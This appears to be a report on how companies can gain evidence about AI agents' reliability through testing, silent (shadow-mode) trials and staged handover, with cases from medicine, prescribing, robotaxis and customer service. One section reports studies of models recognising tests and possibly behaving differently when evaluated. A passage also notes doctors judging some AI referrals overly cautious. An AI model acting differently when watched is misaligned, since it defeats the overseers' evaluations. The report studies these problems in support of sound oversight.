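Companies often start an agent on its easiest work. Suppose 276 of the clerk's 300 clean invoices were domestic and 24 were foreign. The 24 foreign invoices show only that the error rate on foreign invoices is probably below about 12%. More generally, Kaur says that a clean test doesn't put a limit on the failure rate in real use unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

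The form of the input matters as well as the task. Among the nine best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues, the chance of getting all 16 answers right was 83% to 97% on text questions but 64% to 89% on questions with images. A record built on electronic invoices may not hold when suppliers start sending photographs. Even small changes can matter. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but that many were sensitive to the wording of instructions.

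A new model version is a harder problem because the old record describes a different system. The chance that Claude Fable would get all 16 answers right rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, but a company can't assume that every update is an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the original by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure.

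The model can also change without the customer doing anything. During the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Changing a model's settings can also make it less reliable. When the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its chance of getting all 16 right fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A track record should therefore name the exact version and settings, and the clerk should treat any change to them as a reason to resume some checking.

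She could still use the old record by counting each old invoice as a fraction of a new one. At a weight of one-tenth, 3,000 clean old invoices would count as 300 new ones. Choosing the fraction is difficult because Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry evidence across a change by assuming the new version is at least as good as the old one, but the company often doesn't know whether it is.

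### The limits of testing

Engineers met these limits long before AI agents. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that seeing a single failure would take more than a million years on average when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, reached a similar conclusion for driverless cars, which would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving.

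Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

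Office work can be faster to test than a flight computer because its inputs arrive less often. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their extreme requirement takes only 16 days to test. An invoice agent could similarly work through years of old invoices in a short time. But someone has to determine the right answer for each invoice, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take much longer than running the test.

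A company can also arrange the work so that it doesn't need an extremely reliable agent. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. The company could require someone to phone the supplier before any change to the supplier's bank details. If the agent and the phone call each fail once in 100 cases, and their failures are independent, they will both fail only once in 10,000. Confirming the 1-in-100 rate takes about 300 clean cases for each, whereas testing the combination directly would take 30,000.

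The saving depends on failures being independent, which is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli argue that tests can't justify assuming this for separately written programs at such low failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so two programs often fail on the same ones. AI models show the same pattern. In Kelly and colleagues' study, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant in one group of questions, although they came from three companies. A second AI model may therefore miss many of the errors the first one makes. A phone call to a number already on file relies on different information, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

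### When a system can tell it is a test

Even a test with realistic tasks may give the wrong result if the system behaves differently when nothing is at stake. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. A test could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

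There is good evidence that models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on six models whose internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple detector reading that activity would pick out the test more than 70% of the time.

Evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition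 Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

An agent's results on real invoices are better evidence than its results on invented ones. But even real results may not predict how it will handle work with higher stakes. A thousand correct payments of $50 don't show how the agent will handle one of $500,000, because large invoices may be more complicated or the agent may treat them differently.

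### What transparency can add to a short record

Transparency is most useful when it makes a short record more informative. Suppose all 300 payments were correct, but the logs show that the agent never opened the delivery note in six cases. Checking only the payments would miss this 2% rate of skipped checks, which will eventually lead to a bad payment. Kaur makes a similar point that when a harm is too rare for any feasible safety test to rule out, a more sensitive way of detecting trouble can help where a larger test can't. Unsafe steps are more common than losses, so the clerk can measure their rate with far fewer invoices.

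Detailed records also prevent false confidence. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene, which can err by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They found that people who see only the total number of errors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious. An invoice agent's record should likewise separate the bad invoices it paid from the good ones it held back.

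Knowing how an agent works can justify relying on its record for new work. If the clerk can see that the agent uses the same steps for foreign invoices as for domestic ones, apart from converting the currency, she can concentrate her checks on the conversion. Knowing what the agent cannot do may help even more. If the payment software blocks any transfer above $1,000, whatever the agent decides, the possible loss is smaller, so she can check less after a shorter record.

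General reassurance about the vendor adds much less. Suppose the vendor's last five agents all met their reliability targets, and the clerk knows nothing else about its methods. The formula for the next batch gives the sixth agent a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of meeting its target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this kind of estimate is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. They also calculate that a good development process and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

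Plans and self-reports add evidence to a short record only if they give the clerk something to check. If she reads 300 sensible explanations without checking them, she may feel surer, but her evidence is still only the 300 invoices.

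## What can be learned by running an AI system alongside the people who do the job?

A company can build an agent's track record before the agent has any power to do harm. The company gives the agent the same live invoices as its clerks, acts only on the clerks' decisions, and compares the results. This is parallel running, which businesses have long used when they replace one computer system with another.

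### Parallel running in business computing

In an ordinary changeover, staff enter each transaction in both the old system and the new one for an agreed period and compare the outputs. Only the old system's results count during this time, so the real work doesn't suffer if the new system fails to meet the company's criteria. If the new system meets them, it takes over and the company eventually shuts the old one down.

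Running two systems side by side is expensive because staff do much of their work twice, the company maintains both systems, and somebody has to investigate the differences. Some systems can't run side by side, for instance because they can't share a database. The cheapest alternative is to switch everything at once, which leaves nothing to fall back on if the new system fails. Switching one function or department at a time limits the damage from a fault, but some real work depends on the new system from the first phase.

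Canada's federal government replaced its payroll system without a parallel run, and the results were disastrous. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the old system was 40 years old and paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The government had approved C$155 million to build and install the replacement, Phoenix, but the supplier, IBM, put the cost at C$274 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions to stay within budget.

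The Phoenix executives had also planned a pilot in one department, to test Phoenix in a real setting while the old system kept issuing pay. In June 2015 they cancelled it, because Phoenix had major defects and they couldn't reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. On 11 February 2016, the consulting company Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler payrolls and running the two systems in parallel. The executives didn't consider this advice, and 13 days later they launched Phoenix in 34 departments and agencies. The other 67 followed in April.

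About 30% of employees had errors in their pay of 6 April 2016, and about 51% did a year later. By June 2017, outstanding overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million.

A parallel run would probably have exposed many of these errors before they affected anyone's pay, but it wouldn't have fixed them. The department already knew that Phoenix couldn't process retroactive pay. The auditors reviewed 81 functions that were in the system at launch and found that 20% had failed testing and hadn't been retested. The government would also have struggled to staff a parallel run, since advisers at its new pay centre were each handling about 150 employees' files instead of the expected 200. Even a well-run comparison is useful only if somebody is willing to delay the launch when the results are bad.

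### How a silent trial works

Comparing two payroll systems is fairly simple because the pay rules determine the right amount, so any difference means that at least one system is wrong. It is harder to compare an AI system with people, because people make mistakes too and may change their answers if they see what the AI recommends. A silent trial, also called shadow mode, deals with the second problem by hiding the AI's output. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

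1. Before the trial starts, the company writes down how long it will last and what results would justify giving the agent real work.
2. The agent receives each invoice when the clerks do, with the same late or missing documents. It can read the company's records but not change them, and software stores the decisions it would have made.
3. The clerks handle every invoice as usual, without seeing the agent's decisions.
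4. Software logs every invoice on which the agent and the clerks differ.
5. An independent judge decides who was right, without knowing which decision was the agent's.

The company needs separate limits for paying bad invoices and holding back good ones. The earlier formulas for clean records give a rough idea of how many invoices each limit requires.

The judge needs better evidence than the clerks had, because otherwise the judge's decision is just a third opinion. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, lists three possible ways to establish the right answer: agreement among several experts, further laboratory tests, and what later happened to the patient. For an invoice, the judge might check the warehouse or wait for the supplier's next statement.

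Agents are harder to test silently than systems that give a single answer. Suppose an agent would email a supplier to ask about a price. In a silent trial it can't send the email, so it gets no reply, and nobody learns what it would have done next. The company could simulate the reply, or compare the agent with the employee only on the first step that would affect anyone.

A difference from the clerk's method isn't necessarily a mistake either, since there may be several correct ways to do a job. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) calls this the "multiple paths problem". It deals with the problem by showing operators each action the system proposes and counting how often they accept it, but then the trial is no longer silent.

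### What 60 disagreements can show

Suppose the agent and the clerks each decide whether to pay or hold 1,000 invoices. They agree on 940 and disagree on 60. The judge finds that the agent was right in 35 of the disagreements and the clerks in 25.

The agent and the clerks agreed on 94% of the invoices, but the agent's accuracy could be higher or lower than that. An agent that copied every decision the clerks made, including their mistakes, would agree with them 100% of the time. If the clerks were wrong on 35 of 1,000 invoices, a perfect agent would agree with them only 96.5% of the time. A company that required 98% agreement would therefore reject the perfect agent and accept the one that copied the clerks' mistakes.

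Where the two disagreed, the agent made 25 errors that the clerks avoided, and the clerks made 35 that the agent avoided, so the agent was right on ten more invoices. This lead could be luck, since a split at least this uneven would turn up about a quarter of the time if the two were equally good. The count also doesn't reflect how serious each error was.

However, the disagreements can't show how accurate either of them is, because any invoice that both got wrong is among the 940 they agreed on. The table shows how much this matters.

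| Errors shared by agent and clerks | Agent's accuracy | Clerks' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| 20 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 70 | 90.5% | 89.5% |

The agent's lead is one percentage point in every row, so the comparison looks the same whether the invoice process is working well or badly. The agent and the clerks are quite likely to make the same errors when they rely on the same information. In the *TRACE* case, a clerk following the outdated procedure would have approved the $45,000 invoice just as the agent did, and the log would have recorded no difference.

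The judge therefore also needs to check a random sample of the agreed cases. If the judge checks 94 of the 940 and finds two errors, the best estimate is 20 shared errors, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anything from a handful to nearly 70. But the judge has reviewed only 154 invoices instead of 1,000, and the company now knows roughly how many shared errors there could be.

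*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis in several stages, gives some idea of how often agreement can mislead. It compared the verdicts of AI readers with those of human experts. The AI readers were unanimous on 34 of 60 cases and matched the expert majority on 88% of those, so about one unanimous verdict in eight was wrong by the experts' standard. The paper concludes that unanimity is good enough for deciding which cases to send to experts but not for estimating an overall rate. This error rate doesn't carry over directly to the clerks, because people and AI systems may share fewer errors than a group of AI readers does.

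Some companies already check cases that look safe. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes teams that use a language model to score their agent's answers. They send low-scoring answers to experts, but also have people review a random sample of high-scoring ones.

### Silent trials in medicine

Medicine has the richest published evidence, though many of the trials measured only part of what matters. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) searched for trials published from 2015 to 2025 and identified 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria.

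Nearly all of these papers reported technical measures, such as how many of the cases an AI system flagged were real. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked. Without such a check, a good score may show only that the AI agrees with the hospital's records. The papers also gave less attention to how people would use the system and whether patients and staff had any say in it. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said that some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful.

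Even so, a silent trial can expose a failure that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed in Toronto that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions without showing them to the clinicians.

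The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the version that used only images.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 |
| First silent trial | 0.50 |
| First silent trial, after corrections | 0.84 |
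| Second silent trial | 0.92 |

In the first silent trial, the model was no better than guessing. At the cut-off the team had chosen, it flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that weren't. A report that gave only the share of obstructions it caught, 100%, would have made it look perfect.

Kwong and colleagues considered three explanations. The new patients were younger, the obstructions were more often on the right side, and the image files were different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney helped only slightly. The main problem was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the model's performance recovered. The original test couldn't have revealed this, because its images came from the same collection as the training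 images.

The second silent trial is better evidence that the corrections worked, since the team had found them by studying the first trial's data. But in both trials, the correct answers weren't fully independent of clinicians' decisions, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery for it. If surgeons sometimes operated unnecessarily, a model that predicted those operations would be counted as correct.

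A more recent trial, reported in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested a system of several AI agents that read cancer patients' notes to find six side effects of immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the heart or lungs. On 263 older notes, the system had an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1 for detecting current side effects. The researchers then ran it silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, and it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

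The silent scores, unlike the other test's, also covered the likely cause of each side effect and how certain the clinician was, so the drop is not exactly 0.20. Gallifant and colleagues still regard it as real, and attribute it to a wider range of patients and to changes in how clinicians wrote their notes. They recommend continuous monitoring rather than a single test.

Silent trials can also reveal practical problems. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of diagnostic AI, lists inputs that don't arrive reliably, slow responses, and more alerts than staff could handle. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a British hospital trial of AI for chest X-rays in which staff reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards and used them to choose the system's settings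 and prepare its safety documents.

No formal guidelines exist for running silent trials. An international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), aims to write some. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce the project and argue that hospitals use silent trials too rarely and too narrowly. They want hospitals to test whether a system works fairly for local patients, fits the way staff work and keeps data secure, as well as whether it predicts accurately. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, told Adelaide University that the group would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

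### When the trial isn't quite silent

A silent trial compares the AI with people working independently of it, but they may not stay independent. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes an example from the Toronto hospital where the kidney model was used for research. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, ran the clinic for these children and oversaw the model. During its silent trial, she found she could predict how it would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

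The researchers attribute the change to her repeated exposure to the model. She was one person with no comparison group, so her growing experience could also explain some of the change. They see the fall in scans as good for patients, but warn that the same influence could do harm if nobody notices it.

A clerk who learns how the agent decides and begins to decide the same way will also distort the comparison. Disagreements will become rarer even though the agent hasn't improved, and the clerk will share more of its errors. SickKids reports that the team recommends limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care. In a small accounts department, the person who maintains the agent therefore shouldn't also be the clerk it is compared with.

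### Offices and customer service

There seem to be few, if any, published results from silent trials of agents in offices or customer service. Several papers recommend such trials, but a recommendation isn't evidence that they work. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, suggest that small and medium-sized companies run office agents in shadow mode first. They present their framework as a proposal that still needs testing and report no field study of their own. They consider matching invoices to orders and deliveries a suitable job for an agent, but advise against starting with large payments that go out without anyone's approval.

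For agents that look after computer systems, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends a similar start. The agent investigates live alerts but can't change anything, and it gains more authority only after repeated good results. The survey also recommends returning the agent to shadow mode if it begins to take more actions that the evidence doesn't support, or if the monitoring data it depends on change. The agent should then stay in shadow mode until its results are consistently good again.

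The measured results from customer service come from methods other than running an agent silently alongside staff. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its agents on simulated customers, then compares agents in live trials, where they serve real customers. In one live trial, an agent developed this way had a self-service rate 4.9 percentage points higher than the comparison agent's. Simulated customers can't be harmed, but they may not behave like real ones, and the live trial exposes real customers to any remaining faults. A silent trial would fit between the two stages, since it uses real requests without sending the agent's replies.

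Companies may have run silent trials without publishing them, particularly if the agent did badly. Customer service is also awkward to test silently, because what a customer writes next depends on the last reply. Invoice matching is better suited to a silent trial, since most of the documents exist before the agent starts.

### What a silent trial leaves out

In a silent trial, nobody acts on the AI system's output, so the trial can't show what would happen if they did. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can't directly establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload or the time they take to report a result. Finding that out requires showing staff the output.

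After their silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff review 20 clinical notes, some with the AI's suggested labels and some without. The median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242 with the suggestions. Staff graded all six current side effects correctly in 25.9% of reviews with the suggestions and 19.4% without them.

The staff also agreed with each other much more when they had the AI's suggestions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.85 for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other. Yet the overall share of correct severity grades rose only from 80% to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gallifant and colleagues think staff probably anchored on the AI's suggestions, and warn that they might accept its errors too. The silent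 trial couldn't have revealed this, because the staff had no suggestions to follow.

An agent's actions can also change the work it does next. If the invoice agent posts a payment to the wrong order, the next invoice for that order won't match, and the agent may make a second mistake as a result. In a silent trial, only the clerks' postings go into the records, so the agent's errors don't lead to others. Suppliers don't react to the agent during the trial either. Once it is live, a dishonest supplier might discover which invoices it approves and send more like them.

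These gaps are reasons to follow a silent trial with a small amount of live work. The company should still run the silent trial first, because it would reveal basic faults, such as the wrong file format, before anyone got hurt.

### Does parallel running make trust more accurate?

Parallel running gives a company better evidence about an agent, but it won't necessarily make the clerks trust the agent more, or more accurately. Business computing textbooks list growing staff confidence as a benefit, but no study seems to have tested this for AI systems by measuring how a parallel run changes staff trust or reliance.

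The closest figures come from the 17 staff who reviewed the cancer notes. Their average confidence in AI's abilities was 2.4 out of 5 before the study and 3.0 afterwards. But they had used the system's suggestions rather than watching a silent trial, and the before and after questions were worded differently. The study had no comparison group for this question, and higher confidence doesn't show that people had become better at spotting the system's errors.

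Seeing the results of a silent trial could raise or lower staff's trust in the agent. Staff don't see the agent's decisions during the trial, so they learn nothing from it until someone shows them the results. Those results would include the human error rate, which seems to help people compare themselves with a system. But the forecasters studied by Dietvorst and colleagues saw a model outperform them and still avoided using it, and a clerk who sees a list of the agent's 25 errors might do the same.

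A fairly cheap experiment could test whether seeing detailed results from a silent trial improves clerks' calibration. After the trial, the company could give half its clerks the full results, broken down by type of invoice, and tell the others only that the agent had passed. Both groups would then review the same new decisions, some of them wrong. If the details help, the clerks who saw them should accept more of the right decisions and fewer of the wrong ones than the others do.

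## What happened where AI systems took over work in stages?

In a staged replacement, an organisation hands work to an AI system in steps and requires evidence before each one. A silent trial can supply the evidence for the first step, but after that the system's output affects people. Examples come from breast screening, prescribing, driverless taxis and customer service. The evidence varied between steps, from a randomised trial to little more than a count of calls.

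### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace one of them for most scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent scans it rated low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support. The AI never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her scan.

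*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. With two readings for the rest, radiologists would do 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, a cut of 45%. The trial measured a cut of 44%.

Before the trial, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had tested AI on old scans in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021). They checked whether an AI system located the cancers in earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancers had appeared between screenings. Like a silent trial, this test couldn't show how radiologists would behave when they saw the AI's output.

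MASAI could show that because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to reading by two radiologists. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis excluded 19 of them. The table combines detection figures from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

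| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. That difference could have been due to chance, but it was good evidence that detection hadn't fallen. The increase in the full trial was unlikely to be due to chance.

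Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, show what screening may have missed. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group's interval cancer rate must not be more than 20% higher than the other group's. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI narrowly met this limit. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it was better.

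Part of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, which raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If there had been 93 in both, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%.

Some of the extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the women who had them. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra detection was probably beneficial, because most of them were small, invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious because the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

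The final results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined. Any programme that had removed the remaining reader based on the early figures for detection would have done so before anyone knew how many interval cancers to expect.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing AI systems that may eventually issue prescriptions without a doctor's approval. State and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

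Utah's first pilot, which began in January 2026, uses Doctronic's system to renew prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. In October, the state added three more pilots that could lead to care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One lets Nolla Health's system issue new prescriptions for topical acne treatments.

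Nolla's app examines photographs of the patient's face and asks about medical history. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app handles only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The renewal stages below come from *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), and the acne stages come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

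| Doctors' role | Renewals | Acne |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Review a sample | 5–10% each month | Weekly sample |

The acne pilot requires a much shorter record, although writing a new prescription usually takes more judgement than renewing one. That may be reasonable because a bad decision would probably do less harm. Nolla's system chooses among a few skin treatments, while the renewal list includes blood thinners and heart drugs.

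Doctronic supported its application with a study of its AI on 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. Some of the study's authors were also from Doctronic.

Doctronic's agreement with the state on prescription renewals separates the stages by number of patients. The company must also report results, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum standard for them. Poor results therefore wouldn't automatically keep the requirement for doctors' approval in place. The state can still require changes, and either side can end the agreement at any time. Ending it would stop new renewals but wouldn't undo the effects of drugs patients had already taken.

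### What doctors found in the renewal pilot

In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as new laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

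A second doctor then reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the first doctor's 91% approval rate or leave it unchanged, because it did not cover renewals the first doctor had approved. If the first doctor had approved a renewal after missing a dangerous interaction, no second doctor would have looked for it. The doctors also worked with Doctronic and judged the information its AI had gathered. The state has started an independent review.

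Even so, the approval stage probably stopped some questionable prescriptions. For about 3% of the recommended renewals, neither doctor endorsed the prescription on the information available. If that rate held once doctors reviewed prescriptions after they were issued, about 30 of every 1,000 recommended renewals would reach a pharmacy before a doctor questioned them. The small sample makes that estimate rough, and a request for more information doesn't mean the drug would have harmed the patient.

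About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but also had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors were approving everything the AI did, so the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctors together rather than the AI alone. The pilot was still in this approval stage after seven months.

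Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. This might spare patients some needless delays, but the existing track record would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use. The state said it was in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

The dispute over who should decide began before the results came out. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and recommended suspending it immediately. The board argued that even a routine renewal requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals that no doctor reviews when they are made.

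The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and described such agreements as controlled tests. This response addresses the concern about the approval stage but not the objection to what happens after that stage. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

TechTarget reports that the legal scholar Michelle Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injured a patient, and warned that companies may later change a system without the scrutiny it received at first. Nolla's contract addresses part of the first concern. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm caused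 by its AI. It also requires written consent from all parties for changes to the approved proposal.

### What 100 or 500 patients can show

Under the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would support the conclusion that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 would support a limit of about 0.6%. This assumes one prescription per patient, independent errors and doctors who catch every mistake.

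These numbers are large enough to reveal a common fault, such as regularly mistaking another rash for acne, but too small to rule out a rare one. A system that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 prescriptions would probably make none in the first 500.

The renewal pilot's record is longer but covers much more varied work. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, there would be only about 1.3 per drug. Common drugs will have far more, and some drugs may have none. An error-free record across all 250 would therefore be little evidence of how well the system handles an uncommon drug, and the state could reasonably let doctors stop approving renewals for some drugs long before others.

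Sampling is also slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and five are wrong. Doctors who check 5% of the renewals will find one error every four months on average, if they recognise the errors they see. By then about 20 patients will have received a wrong renewal. A sample weighted towards risky drugs, with some routine cases chosen at random, would probably reveal serious errors sooner.

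### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, removed its safety drivers one area at a time. These employees had sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The company opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 and later expanded to other cities. In California, it needed permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate without a driver and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

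In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because stalled cars had got in the way of emergency crews.

A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless cars. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

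The differences are large, but Waymo produced the comparison and had to estimate the human crash rate. The human figures include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver in a new one. Also, 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to compare deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so the expected number for average drivers over that distance is less than one.

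A good overall safety record can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A regulator that looked only at injuries would have had no reason to act until a car injured a child.

Cruise had reached the same stage as Waymo but soon lost its permission. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

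On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging, but Cruise said it had played the full video.

Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had meant to let officials learn what happened from the video. Poor internet connections interfered with some showings, and staff didn't point out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Even with the whole recording, officials would have needed someone to point out the most important part. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

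Cruise needed permits to operate, so the state could suspend them within weeks, but it relied on the company for much of the evidence that would justify a suspension. A stage can be reversed in practice only if those with the power to reverse it get prompt and accurate reports of failures.

### Customer service

Companies that replace customer service staff with AI usually set their own conditions for doing so. In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. These figures measured the volume of work, but Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

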